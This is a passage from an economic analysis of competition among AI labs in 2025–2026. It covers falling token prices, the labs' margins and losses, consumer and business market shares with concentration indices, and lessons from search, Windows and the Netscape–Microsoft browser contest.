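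The evidence on entry fits Sutton's theory but is thin. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of developers with models on OpenRouter rose from 43 to 85 during 2025. The number making closed models stayed at 10 from April to December, even as the market grew quickly, but eight months is too short to show that the number of closed-model developers has stopped growing.

A company with enough money can also enter at the frontier. Korinek and Vipra note that xAI had one of the top three models on the LMSYS leaderboard within 17 months of its founding. This suggests that money is a greater obstacle to entry than secret knowledge, as it would be if the labs were competing in the way Sutton described.

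### How far have prices fallen?

The price of a given level of quality has fallen fast. Demirer and colleagues tracked the cheapest model available at each level of test scores and found that the price of matching GPT-4 fell by a factor of about 1,000 in two years. The price of matching o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, fell at least as fast.

Prices for the newest models have followed a different pattern. Demirer and colleagues found that closed models usually kept their launch price and that their replacements often cost about the same. For example, Anthropic introduced Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet at nearly identical prices. Customers kept moving to better models, so the average price they paid stayed fairly stable through 2025, at about $1 per million tokens sent to a model and $2 to $4 per million tokens it generated.

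OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens for o3 early in 2025 and $1.25 for the more capable GPT-5 in August, according to Goldstein and Salib. But in an average week, only about 2 percent of closed models' prices changed, compared with over 5 percent of open models' prices.

By late 2026, prices for the newest models were under more pressure. OpenAI lowered the price of its latest model to attract business customers, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese account of Wall Street Journal reporting. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that cheaper new models and contract discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million. Without those price reductions, its third-quarter revenue would have been about 3.5 percent higher.

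Lower prices need not reduce a lab's revenue, since customers may use more. Narayanan and Kapur think growing use could more than make up for falling token prices. But Demirer and colleagues estimate that when one company hosting a model cuts its price by 10 percent, use of its service rises by only slightly more than 10 percent in the short run. Some of that increase probably comes from competitors, so total spending may not rise. Over several years, price cuts could increase use by more as companies find new uses for cheap tokens.

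Falling prices alone don't show that competition is fierce, because the cost of running models is falling too. Suppose a lab charges $10 for work that costs it $8 to do. Two years later, it charges $5 and the work costs $2. Its price has halved, but its gross margin, the share of the price left after running costs, has risen from 20 percent to 60 percent. Gross margin is a better test of competition than price.

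### What the labs' 2026 accounts show

Under Bertrand competition, gross margins on selling tokens would be close to zero. In late 2024, Korinek and Vipra thought the market was close to this because observers reported that leading labs' prices barely covered the cost of running their models. The financial data firm PitchBook (2026) estimated Anthropic's gross margin in the second quarter of 2026 at about 44 percent, well below the 75 percent or more that business software firms usually earn, but far from zero. The estimate is rough because PitchBook based it on computing data before Anthropic published its accounts.

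A lab with a healthy gross margin can still lose money, because gross margin doesn't count the research and training costs that operating profit subtracts. The adjusted figures below leave out pay in company shares and, for Anthropic, charges for a program that matches employees' donations.

| Lab and quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Adjusted operating result | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, second | $11.6 billion | $2.2 billion profit | 19% |
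| Anthropic, third | $17.0 billion | $2.5 billion profit | 15% |
| OpenAI, second | $6.7 billion | $10.1 billion loss | −150% |
| OpenAI, third | $10.0 billion | $10.9 billion loss | −109% |

Anthropic is close to breaking even without these adjustments. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company mainly blames the loss on the $5 billion it spent renting computing power at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under long contracts. The donation program cost another $2 billion, none of it in cash.

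The expensive rentals fit Goldstein and Salib's description of a full factory. When a lab grows faster than its supply of chips, extra tokens become more expensive to produce, and a rival with spare chips may be able to supply them for less. The rival could lose this advantage as Anthropic's long-term capacity becomes available.

Anthropic also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year. Most of the loss was an accounting charge for the increased value of notes that investors can convert into shares. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls the company profitable, citing its positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in those six months and the $131 billion it had on hand.

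OpenAI is in a much weaker position. It lost $1.09 for every dollar of revenue in the third quarter, or $1.35 counting the $2.6 billion it paid staff in shares. The loss per dollar has shrunk since the second quarter, but its adjusted costs rose by about $4.1 billion while its revenue rose by $3.3 billion. OpenAI can keep going only as long as investors cover its losses. Google needs less outside money because it can pay for its models from a business with annual revenue of over $400 billion.

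The two labs' profit margins are not fully comparable. 凤凰网's *OpenAI第三季度营收首次达100亿美元，环比增长近50%* (2026) explains that Anthropic counts the full value of sales through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partners' sales. If a customer pays a cloud company $100 and the lab keeps $80, Anthropic's method gives revenue of $100 and OpenAI's gives $80. The profit is the same either way, but it is a smaller percentage of $100. This makes Anthropic's lead in revenue look larger than it is and its profit margin look smaller.

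Anthropic has also committed to spending about $895 billion over roughly two decades, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. That is about thirteen years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. Google's cloud business is due to receive $121 billion of the total, so Google will profit from the growth of a rival lab.

Long contracts for computing power make each token cheaper but turn a running cost into a fixed one. A lab that needs less computing power than it expected still has to pay, so it gains from selling tokens at almost any price. If several labs have bought too much at once, prices could fall well below the level needed to cover their contracts.

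Something similar happened to telecommunications companies in the late 1990s. Narayanan and Kapur recount that network capacity grew 186,000-fold in seven years, prices collapsed, and the companies lost about $2 trillion in market value. A lab could fail in the same way even if it had a good model and plenty of customers.

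## Who holds the consumer chatbot market and the business market?

Labs need enough customers for their current models to pay for the next ones, but estimates of market share vary widely. The analytics firm Sensor Tower (2026) reported in June that ChatGPT's share of the market for AI assistants had fallen below half for the first time. Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026) gives the shares at the end of May as 46.4 percent for ChatGPT, 27.7 percent for Gemini and 10.3 percent for Claude. The marketing firm Graphite estimated that ChatGPT had more than 81 percent in September and that every rival had less than 10 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026).

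Both estimates can be right, because Sensor Tower counts people and Graphite counts sessions, or separate uses of a website or app. Suppose 100 people use chatbot A once a day, and 60 of them also use chatbot B once a week. A has 100 users and B has 60, so A has 62.5 percent of the combined total. But A has 700 sessions a week and B has 60, so A has about 92 percent of the sessions.

### Why estimates of ChatGPT's share disagree

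Sunil (2026), in *ChatGPT’s market share goes below 50% for the first time*, reports the user counts behind Sensor Tower's market shares. ChatGPT had over 1.1 billion monthly users, Gemini 662 million and Claude 245 million. These counts match the shares only if the total is about 2.4 billion, which seems to be the sum of every assistant's users. If so, someone who uses both ChatGPT and Gemini is counted twice, and more than 46 percent of chatbot users must use ChatGPT.

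Users also spend more time on ChatGPT, averaging about 215 minutes a month, compared with 120 for Claude and 100 for Gemini, according to Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026* (Huang, 2026). Multiplying these averages by each chatbot's number of users gives ChatGPT about 71 percent of the time people spend with the three. This figure is rough because the averages may cover only mobile apps, but it is much closer to Graphite's estimate than to 46 percent.

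Mobile apps explain much of the remaining difference. Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026) uses Similarweb's estimates of web traffic. In October, ChatGPT had 56.6 percent of web visits to the seven largest chatbots, Gemini had 24.7 percent and Claude 11.7 percent. But according to Graphite's *AI Is Much Bigger Than You Think*, 83 percent of AI use takes place in apps. Web visits made up only about 10 billion of the 76 billion sessions Graphite counted in September. Excluding web visits, ChatGPT's share rises to about 84 percent.

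A web visit lasts until the person has been inactive for 30 minutes, but app sessions have no fixed cutoff, so several quick looks at a phone may count as several sessions. This favors a chatbot that people open often for short questions over one that they use for an hour on a single job. Graphite sells services that help companies appear in search results and AI answers, and it acknowledges that it gains from arguing that AI use is large. This is more reason to doubt its totals than to doubt how it divides them between chatbots.

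The size of ChatGPT's lead depends on the measure. In Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026), 44 percent of American adults said they had ever used ChatGPT, 24 percent Gemini and 6 percent Claude. Something Inc., a marketing firm, cites a study in which ChatGPT accounted for 92.4 percent of the visits that chatbots sent to other companies' websites.

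The concentration index that competition authorities use, the sum of the squared percentage shares, is called the Herfindahl index. A single monopolist scores 10,000. Sensor Tower's three largest shares give

46.4² + 27.7² + 10.3² ≈ 3,026

and the remaining assistants, with less than 5 percent each, can add at most about 75. On Graphite's figures, ChatGPT's 81 percent alone contributes 6,561.

| What the source counts | Month in 2026 | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude | Herfindahl index |
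|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly users of websites and apps (Sensor Tower) | May | 46.4% | 27.7% | 10.3% | 3,030 to 3,100 |
| Web visits (Momentic) | October | 56.6% | 24.7% | 11.7% | about 3,970 |
| Web and app sessions (EconoTimes) | September | 81% | under 10% | under 10% | 6,630 to 6,740 |

Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would make a market just as concentrated. The chatbot market is about as concentrated as one with 3.3 equal firms when measured by users, or 1.5 when measured by sessions. All three index values are far above 1,800, the American threshold for a highly concentrated market.

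User counts are better for estimating how many people could easily leave ChatGPT, because they include everyone who already knows a rival. Session counts are better for judging where people go by habit and which company could earn the most from advertising.

### Is ChatGPT's lead shrinking?

ChatGPT's share has fallen on every measure that goes back a year or so. Its share of web visits dropped from 79 percent in May 2025 to 53.7 percent a year later. According to Apptopia's figures in Fortune (2026), its share of the app market fell from 69.1 percent in January 2025 to 45.3 percent in January 2026, while Gemini's rose from 14.7 to 25.2 percent. Graphite put ChatGPT at 89 percent of sessions in late 2025 and 81 percent in September 2026, though some of that drop may come from the addition of DeepSeek to the comparison.

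ChatGPT's share fell mainly because its rivals grew, not because large numbers of people left. Its website received between 5.35 and 6.17 billion visits every month from July 2025 to October 2026. OpenAI now reports about 1.2 billion weekly users, up from 900 million in February, according to International Business Times' *ChatGPT vs Gemini vs Grok vs Claude* (2026). Google reports more than a billion monthly users for Gemini. The two user counts are not comparable, since someone who opens a chatbot once a month counts as a monthly user but usually not as a weekly one.

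The trend has also partly reversed. ChatGPT's share of web visits recovered to 57.4 percent by September, then slipped to 56.6 percent in October. Gemini's share peaked at 28.6 percent in June and then fell for four months, while Claude's rose 1.9 points in October. The Herfindahl index computed from these web shares fell from about 6,350 in May 2025 to 3,840 in April 2026, then edged up to 3,970 in October.

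The chatbot market has been shifting from one dominant product to a leader with two strong challengers. The share of web visits that ChatGPT lost went to those two rivals, not to smaller ones. DeepSeek, Grok, Perplexity and Microsoft's Copilot together fell from 12 percent of web visits in May 2025 to 7 percent in October 2026. Perplexity's visits fell by 60 percent in a year.

The leader also depends on the country. Gemini led ChatGPT in Italy in September, with 44.8 percent of visits to 43.5 percent, and was close behind it in Vietnam and Turkey. In China, DeepSeek had 73 percent of visits to these seven chatbots, but the comparison leaves out larger Chinese assistants such as Doubao.

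Chatbots may not be a separate market. An OpenAI study of a million conversations classed about half of ChatGPT prompts as requests for information or advice. Graphite added those requests to ordinary web searches and estimated that Google had 71 percent of the combined total in late 2025 and ChatGPT 20 percent. If people use ChatGPT as a substitute for a search engine, Google is the dominant firm. Graphite cautions that people would not typically have typed many of these requests into a search engine, so the comparison probably exaggerates the overlap.

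### Who leads among businesses

Anthropic leads the business market on most measures. In the first nine months of 2026, customers who pay by use brought in $26.3 billion, or 79 percent of its revenue, and subscriptions brought in $6.9 billion, according to the research firm Sacra's figures from Anthropic's IPO filing, updated on November 2. If the third quarter had the same split, Anthropic earned about $13.4 billion from pay-by-use customers, more than the roughly $10 billion OpenAI earned that quarter from all its customers, including ChatGPT subscribers.

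The comparison is imperfect because some pay-by-use customers are individuals and Anthropic counts the full value of sales through cloud companies. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft would have to keep more than 40 percent of what they collect for Anthropic before its pay-by-use revenue fell to OpenAI's total.

Most of this money comes from large accounts. Rijo reports that more than 11,900 customers paid Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September, and that about 250 of them paid over $10 million. The whole group brought in $26.1 billion, or 74 percent of the year's revenue, and about 40 million smaller customers brought in the rest. Large customers therefore paid about $2.2 million each on average, compared with about $230 for smaller ones.

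Anthropic's five largest customers accounted for about 25 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of the year, according to Fried (2026), *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*. Anthropic could lose much of its lead if a few of them left. But most large companies could spend far more. Half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year, and these customers spent less than 0.1 percent of their total expenses on it in the third quarter.

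A small part of Anthropic's revenue may come from rivals. The company estimated that 5 to 7 percent came from customers who broke its rules, and some outside experts think many of them were using Claude's answers to train other models.

Anthropic's existing customers have driven much of its growth. Net revenue retention was about 900 percent, according to the filing, meaning that customers from a year earlier now spend about nine times as much, even after subtracting those who left. Total third-quarter revenue was about twelve times that of a year before. If the two figures cover similar periods, those customers account for roughly three quarters of current revenue.

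### How quickly the order changed

OpenAI began with a large lead, but in Menlo Ventures' survey its share of business use halved between the end of 2023 and the middle of 2025. Menlo invests in Anthropic, so it gains if people believe Anthropic is winning. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* notes that Menlo has since surveyed a larger group, 495 American decision-makers, but that doesn't remove the conflict of interest. The a16z survey of 100 executives has the opposite conflict, because a16z invests in OpenAI.

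Anthropic has overtaken OpenAI among the American businesses in Ramp's payment records. In March 2025, 7 percent of them paid Anthropic. By October, 14.3 percent did, compared with 35.8 percent for OpenAI, according to Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic* (2025). Six months later Anthropic led by 34.4 to 32.3 percent, as Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026) reported. In August 2026, Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* put Anthropic at 43.8 percent, with a growing lead.

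Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*, released between April and August, put Anthropic at 42.4 percent and OpenAI at 39.5 percent. Both are more than seven points above their April levels, possibly because Ramp changed how it counts or its mix of customers changed. Anthropic's lead, about two points in April and three in the later release, is therefore a better guide than either firm's level.

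The Decoder notes that Ramp counts the companies that pay each lab, not how much they spend, and that its customers are mostly American. The data probably also miss companies that buy Claude only through a cloud provider, or that get Gemini or Copilot as part of their office software. Ramp's figures also can't be used to calculate a Herfindahl index, because a company that pays two labs counts toward both.

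A lab's share of API use also depends on the measure. If lab A sells 1 million tokens at $10 per million and lab B sells 9 million at $1 per million, B has 90 percent of the tokens but A has 53 percent of the revenue. On OpenRouter, OpenAI's cheap GPT-5.6 Luna ranked third by tokens in mid-August, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 ranked ninth. Anthropic could still earn more per customer, since its most expensive model, Fable 5.1, costs $50 per million output tokens.

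### What coding tools contributed

Anthropic's rise in the business market coincided with the growth of coding agents. It launched Claude Code in February 2025, and OpenAI followed with Codex agents in April and May. Customers were spending on Claude Code at an annual rate of $1 billion by November 2025 and $2.5 billion by February 2026, according to InterCapital. An analyst in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* calls Claude Code the biggest catalyst for the company's growth.

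Claude Code brought in roughly 13 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first quarter of 2026. Its sales were running at $2.5 billion a year, or about $210 million a month, while Anthropic earned about $1.6 billion a month. Other companies' programming tools also run on Claude through the API, so the total from coding is larger, but it can't be calculated from these figures.

Anthropic launched its coding agent only two or three months before its rivals, yet it kept gaining business customers for more than a year afterward. Customers may have stayed because they had built their work around Claude Code, or because Claude models remained better at programming. If quality is the main reason, a better model from OpenAI or Google could end Anthropic's lead.

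Ara Kharazian, the economist who runs Ramp's index, expects Anthropic's position to be fragile. Anthropic earns more when customers use expensive models, which gives them a reason to look for cheaper ones, and Uber's chief technology officer has said that Uber had already used up its AI budget for 2026. Market shares can also change quickly. VentureBeat (2026) reports that Anthropic's share of businesses had quadrupled in a year while OpenAI's had hardly moved. In his update on August's figures, Kharazian again named the spread of cheaper models as a threat to the labs, along with mediocre demand for Anthropic's Fable 5.

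AI companies that sell finished products can also drive away customers who build on their models. Spellbook, which makes contract-review software, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic began selling its own legal product, according to a Forbes report that Sacra cites.

### Habit and brand

People who use a chatbot for everyday questions have little reason to compare it with others, and most use only one. ChatGPT was the first popular chatbot, and its name is the one many people know. In the Pew survey, 61 percent of adults under 30 had used ChatGPT, 30 percent had used Gemini, and 10 percent had used Claude. The forecasting firm Emarketer expected only 5.4 percent of American internet users to use Claude in 2026, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*, and one of its analysts called Claude "just not competitive as a consumer AI platform."

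Claude has since done better than that judgment suggests. At the end of February, OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon after Anthropic had declined one. In the week of March 9, Americans uninstalled ChatGPT about three times as often as usual, and many appeared to switch to Claude. Visits to Claude's website more than doubled from 290 million in February to 614 million in March, then rose to about a billion a month and stayed there through the summer.

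This episode shows that consumers can break a habit quickly if they have a strong enough reason. The reason here was political and did not depend on a new model from Anthropic. In consumer markets, a lab's reputation can matter more than a modest lead in quality.

### Defaults and bundles

Google can make its assistant the default, meaning the option people get unless they choose another, or bundle it with other products, because it controls Android, Search, Gmail and a popular package of office software. Suppose a chatbot subscription is worth $30 a month to someone and costs $20, leaving a benefit of $10. An assistant that comes with their phone is worth $15 to them and costs nothing extra. They choose the worse assistant because it leaves them $5 better off.

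Google also answers questions with AI inside its search engine. The Next Web's *AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with ads* cites an estimate that Google's AI summaries appear in nearly four in ten American searches, and that 95 percent of ChatGPT users still use Google. The chatbot shares in the table exclude these summaries, and web visits also miss much of Gemini's use on Android phones, so Gemini's 24.7 percent share of web visits understates its position.

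Microsoft's experience shows that putting a chatbot in front of people is not enough to keep them using it. Copilot comes with Windows, the Edge browser and Microsoft's office software, and in the Pew survey 17 percent of American adults said they had used it, nearly three times as many as had used Claude. Yet Copilot had only 0.7 percent of web visits in October. That figure leaves out use inside Microsoft's other products, where most Copilot use takes place, but the American audience of the 365 Copilot app also fell by 31 percent in a year, so many people who try Copilot apparently don't come back.

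Businesses are also offered bundles, but a large company can compare the bundled product with a rival before buying and can pay for both, while consumers rarely do either.

### Free use and advertising

Most chatbot users pay nothing, so labs have to cover the cost of serving them some other way. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in early 2026, and Huang reports that the number of ads shown rose more than sevenfold between March and May, though ads were still rare. Advertising makes frequent use much more valuable. By Graphite's figures, if every session earned one cent, ChatGPT would bring in about $610 million a month and the other five chatbots about $150 million combined.

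An advertising leader could use its ad income to offer a better free product, which would attract more users and then more advertisers. This feedback loop wouldn't depend on user data or on users talking to one another. But Google and Meta, the OpenAI rivals with the most advertising experience, are much larger than OpenAI and could pay for free use with income from their existing businesses.

Anthropic relies on paying customers instead of ads. About 13 percent of Claude's users pay for a subscription, according to Sunil. Sensor Tower estimates that Claude's average monthly revenue per mobile user in the United States rose from less than 50 cents in September 2025 to $2.76 in May 2026. A chatbot can therefore support itself with a small market share if enough of its users pay, which makes it easier for several labs to survive in the consumer market.

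### Buyers who can test the product

Business customers are much better at finding the best model because they can test models on many more cases. In late 2024, OpenAI's best model would have beaten Google's in about 55 percent of comparisons on the LMSYS leaderboard. At that rate, a person who tried both on 21 questions would see the weaker model win most of them about a third of the time. A company that tested them on 1,000 cases would pick the wrong one about once in a thousand attempts.

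Companies can more easily tell whether a better model is worth paying for when its results are easy to check. Suppose lab A's model fixes 60 of every 100 software bugs and lab B's fixes 50, and each bug that a model fails to fix costs $40 of a programmer's time. A's model saves the company $400 more than B's for every 100 bugs, so it is worth paying up to $4 more per bug to use it. The company can learn this within a day by running its usual tests. There is no such test for a birthday speech or a holiday plan, so a person who gets a slightly worse one may never know.

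When customers can check a model's work, they respond strongly to a lead in quality, and they can use the same tests to notice when that lead is gone. This fits how quickly businesses adopted Anthropic's models. Consumers respond weakly to quality, which slows a better rival's growth and protects the firm they started with. Some business work is hard to check, which makes it closer to the consumer case.

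### Which market is nearer to tipping?

The consumer market looks closer to tipping than the business market. ChatGPT leads on every worldwide measure in the table, most people use one chatbot, and advertising could reward the firm with the most frequent users. But a market tips when the leader's advantage helps it gain still more share, and ChatGPT's share fell for most of the past year even though it had far more users than any rival. Its recovery since May is small and only a few months old.

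Businesses have moved toward Anthropic quickly, but its revenue lead over OpenAI has stopped growing in relative terms. Its revenue was 1.73 times OpenAI's in the second quarter of 2026 and 1.70 times in the third, when both companies grew by almost half. If the lead were reinforcing itself, that ratio should have risen. The business market may have a series of temporary leaders, with OpenAI ahead until 2025 and Anthropic since then, although both still sell to many of the same companies.

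Several developments would change this picture. If ChatGPT's share of sessions kept falling while Gemini and Claude users spent more time on them, that would mean people who try a second chatbot eventually make it a habit, and the consumer market would look much less likely to tip. If ChatGPT's share of both users and sessions rose for a year or more as its advertising income grew, tipping would become the better explanation. Google could also win by moving people from its search engine to Gemini, and this would show up late in the usual counts of chatbot visits.

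The share of companies paying two labs is the most useful figure to watch in the business market. It doubled in the year to January 2026, from 8 to 16 percent of all businesses in Ramp's data. Kharazian (2026) gives two possible explanations. Engineers and sales teams may prefer different models, in which case companies will keep paying for both, or companies may be trying a second supplier before settling on one. The market would be tipping toward one supplier if the overlap began to shrink and Anthropic kept its customers even after a rival released a clearly better programming model.

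## What do search engines, operating systems and cloud computing suggest about AI?

ChatGPT is four years old, so it is too early to tell whether the leading AI firms will keep their customers. Older digital markets have had time to settle. Web search ended up with one dominant firm, personal computers with one dominant operating system, phones with two, and cloud computing with a few large suppliers. Different mechanisms produced these results, and only some of those mechanisms are present in AI.

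### Why most people use Google

Google handles about 90 percent of the world's web searches, although its rivals are free and take seconds to reach. Google may be better, but it is also the default on most phones and browsers, many people have never tried anything else, and Google can use its visitors' clicks to learn which results answer a search best.

Google paid phone makers, wireless carriers and browser developers more than $26 billion in 2021 to make its search engine the default, and Apple alone received an estimated $20 billion in 2022, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) in the federal antitrust case against the company.

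Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, ran an experiment to test these explanations against each other. In March and April 2024 they recruited American desktop users through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Participants installed a browser extension that recorded their searches for two months, and 1,461 of them completed the study. About 96 percent used Google at the start.

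The researchers divided the Google users at random into four groups. They asked people in the first group to choose a default search engine and helped them set it. They offered the second group $1, $10 or $25 to use Microsoft's Bing for two weeks, and then asked them to choose a default. They offered the third group $10 to switch to Bing for two days, and then did not remind them to switch back. The control group learned how to edit bookmarks.

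| Group of Google users | Bing's share of searches during the paid period | Bing's share afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Control | no payment | 1% |
| Asked to choose a default | no payment | about 2% |
| Paid for two weeks, then asked to choose | 60% | 22% |
| Paid for two days, then left alone | 73% | about 40% |

Asking people to choose a search engine hardly changed anything, so most Google users were not staying just because switching was a nuisance. Many more people picked Bing among those who had first used it for two weeks. In a later survey of those who stayed with Bing, 66 percent said it was better than they had expected and 57 percent said they had got used to it. Many Google users had apparently been avoiding Bing without knowing what it was like.

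The third group was even more likely to keep using Bing, partly through inattention. Of those still using it two months later, 42 percent said they had forgotten to switch back or found switching too much effort, while 38 percent said they preferred Bing.

Allcott and colleagues used these results to estimate a model. The market share of the search engine that is not the default is

(1 − φ) × S

where φ is the fraction of people who never reconsider their default. S is the fraction of everyone else who would choose the rival, given what they believe about its quality and what switching would cost them. The estimate of φ was 34 percent, and the cost of switching was negligible. Among people whose browser comes with Google, a rival could therefore never win more than 66 percent, however good it was.

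If everyone knew how good Google and Bing were and paid attention, Bing's share of American desktop searches would rise from 11 to 24 percent. Google would still have about three quarters, so most of its lead comes from people preferring it.

People also responded weakly to quality. For some participants, the extension secretly reversed the order of Bing's results, putting the least relevant links first. Bing's share fell by an estimated 3 percentage points, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero, though the true effect could have been as large as 9 points. Decisiveness, as the term is used for AI models, therefore appears to be low in search.

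### How much did click data help Google?

Search is the standard example of a data flywheel, but the measured effect was small. Allcott and colleagues studied Bing's internal records and found that its results improved as it handled more searches, though by less and less. With access to Google's data, Bing's click-through rate, the share of searches in which people click on a result, would rise from 23.5 to 24.8 percent. Because better results attract few users, sharing the data would barely change market shares.

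The researchers acknowledge that this part of the study rests on strong assumptions. Britain's competition authority took a different view in 2020, when it worried that helping people switch would achieve little until rivals had enough search data to improve. The experiment covered only desktop computers, and the participants were younger and better educated than Americans in general. Three of the five researchers had worked at Microsoft Research, and another had been a litigation consultant for Google.

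The same model predicts what different policies would do:

- Showing people a choice of search engines when they first install Google's Chrome browser would raise Bing's share by 1.3 points.
- Making Bing the default everywhere would raise it by 39 points, but would cost the average consumer $73 a year, because many people would be stuck with an engine they like less.
- Making Bing the default and then asking people to choose after some time would cut Google's share by 15 points and leave consumers about as well off as before.

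The most useful lesson for chatbots is that people can underestimate a rival they have never used. Most chatbot users open only one app. Claude's web traffic stayed high after the political dispute of March 2026, much as many people in the experiment stayed with Bing after the payments stopped.

### What the court ordered Google to do

In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally protected its monopoly through contracts that made it the exclusive default search engine. Google's share of American searches had risen from 80 percent in 2009 to 89 percent in 2020. Half of all American searches went through browsers and devices covered by the contracts, and another 20 percent went through copies of Chrome that people had downloaded themselves.

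In September 2025, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia refused the government's requests to make Google sell Chrome and stop paying for default placement. It instead banned exclusive contracts and ordered Google to share part of its search index, its database of web pages, and some data about how people use its results. Google must also sell search results and ads to qualified competitors while they build their own technology. The court did not require choice screens, partly because nobody had shown that they increase competition. Mondaq's *Antitrust Remedies in United States v Google* reports that the final judgment was issued on December 5, 2025, and lasts six years.

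Mehta allowed the payments for two main reasons. First, companies such as Apple would probably keep Google as the default without payment because their customers prefer it, so under a ban Google would save billions of dollars and lose little. Second, Mozilla depends on the payments and feared that losing them could put its Firefox browser out of business. Mehta also thought a ban could hurt consumers, and cited an earlier version of Allcott and colleagues' study as evidence.

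The judge recognized that the payments give companies a strong reason to stick with Google. According to Cloudwards' *Google Avoids Harshest Measures In Landmark Antitrust Case*, he said he would reconsider a ban on them if the other remedies failed to restore competition. If the experiment is a good guide, sharing click data will have little effect on market shares, and the ban he declined to order is the remedy most likely to change them.

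Both sides have appealed. The government asked the appeals court to reverse the decision that let Google keep sharing ad revenue with Apple and others, MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reported in July. Google wants the court to throw out the monopoly finding, according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that both asked for a hearing as soon as December 9.

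### What the court said about generative AI

No witness at the original trial described AI chatbots as a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the remedies hearing did. The judge wrote that the arrival of chatbots "changed the course of this case." One sign of the threat was that Google searches in Apple's Safari browser had fallen for the first time in 22 years, which an Apple executive thought might be due to chatbots.

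The evidence was mixed. Google's AI summaries had increased searches by 1.5 to 2 percent. People also still relied on search engines to shop and to find particular websites, and the latter accounts for nearly 12 percent of Google searches.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia described the AI market as "highly competitive." Newcomers such as DeepSeek and xAI had quickly reached the top ten, investors were supplying plenty of money, and no model stayed far ahead for long. The description dates from 2025 and relies heavily on testimony from executives at Google and OpenAI, and Google had an interest in making the market look competitive.

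Mehta nevertheless worried that Google could use its strength in search to dominate AI. He extended the ban on exclusive contracts to the Gemini app, so a phone maker can install Gemini and ChatGPT on the same phone. Google also can't require phone makers to install Gemini as a condition of getting Google's app store.

AI companies can also qualify for Google's search data, which may help them more than it would help Bing. To handle questions about recent events, a chatbot needs to base its answers on search results, a technique called grounding. A lab without its own search index has to get those results from someone else. OpenAI had asked Google for a partnership to supply them, and Google declined.

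### Why Windows dominated and phones have two systems

Windows won the personal computer market through an indirect network effect, in which customers chose the system with the most programs and software firms wrote for the system with the most customers. In the government's antitrust case against Microsoft, lawyers and judges called this the applications barrier to entry.

The barrier was highest for specialized software. Suppose adapting a program to a second operating system costs $200,000, and one in a thousand of that system's users buys it for $20. The program earns 2 cents per user, so the work is profitable only if the system has more than 10 million users. A system with 5 million users might get a popular word processor, but not software for dentists or surveyors, and a customer who needs even one specialized program will buy Windows.

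IBM faced this problem in the 1990s with its OS/2 Warp system. The trial judge found in 1999 that OS/2 had run about 2,500 programs and reached 10 percent of the market at its peak. Windows ran more than 70,000 programs and had at least 95 percent of the market by the time of the trial.

On phones, Apple's iOS and Google's Android each have far more users than an app maker needs to cover the cost of a second version of its app. Most people carry one phone, so a bank that skips the iPhone can't reach most iPhone owners through an app. App makers therefore serve both systems, and neither system can use its apps to drive out the other. Microsoft's Windows Phone, which arrived in 2010, never had enough users to attract the same apps, and Microsoft eventually gave it up.

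Money from search also helps keep Android competitive. Samsung told the court in the Google case that losing Google's payments would weaken its position against rivals, and T-Mobile said it used the money to subsidize Android phones. A market with two systems may therefore depend partly on one of them having a rich owner.

AI has little of this barrier so far, because the labs share a standard for connectors and a model behind an API is easy to replace. Some agents can also operate ordinary software by reading the screen and clicking buttons, so nobody has to write a special version for them. The barrier could still grow if companies wrote many tools that worked with only one lab's agents.

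### How Microsoft beat Netscape

The applications barrier also explains why Microsoft feared a web browser. A program that runs inside a browser works on any operating system, so if enough software moved to the web, customers would no longer need Windows. The court in the Microsoft case used the term "middleware" for software like the browser, which sits between the operating system and other programs.

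*Antitrust Similarities and Differences Between Browser Competition and AI Competition* (Chan, Fukushima and Sengupta, 2026) compares the browser contest between Netscape and Microsoft with the one between OpenAI and Google. Netscape released its Navigator browser in December 1994, and three quarters of internet users had adopted it within four months. Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates declared the internet the company's top priority in May 1995. Microsoft then gave away its own browser, Internet Explorer, with Windows and restricted how Netscape could distribute Navigator.

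In 1996, Internet Explorer was still slightly worse than Netscape's browser, but it was free and already on people's computers. Netscape needed to earn money from its browser, and it agreed to sell itself to the internet company AOL in 1998. OpenAI similarly took Google by surprise in 2022, and Google responded by building its own chatbot and putting it into Search, Android and Chrome.

Chan and colleagues, who work at the consulting firm Bates White, see three main differences between the two contests.

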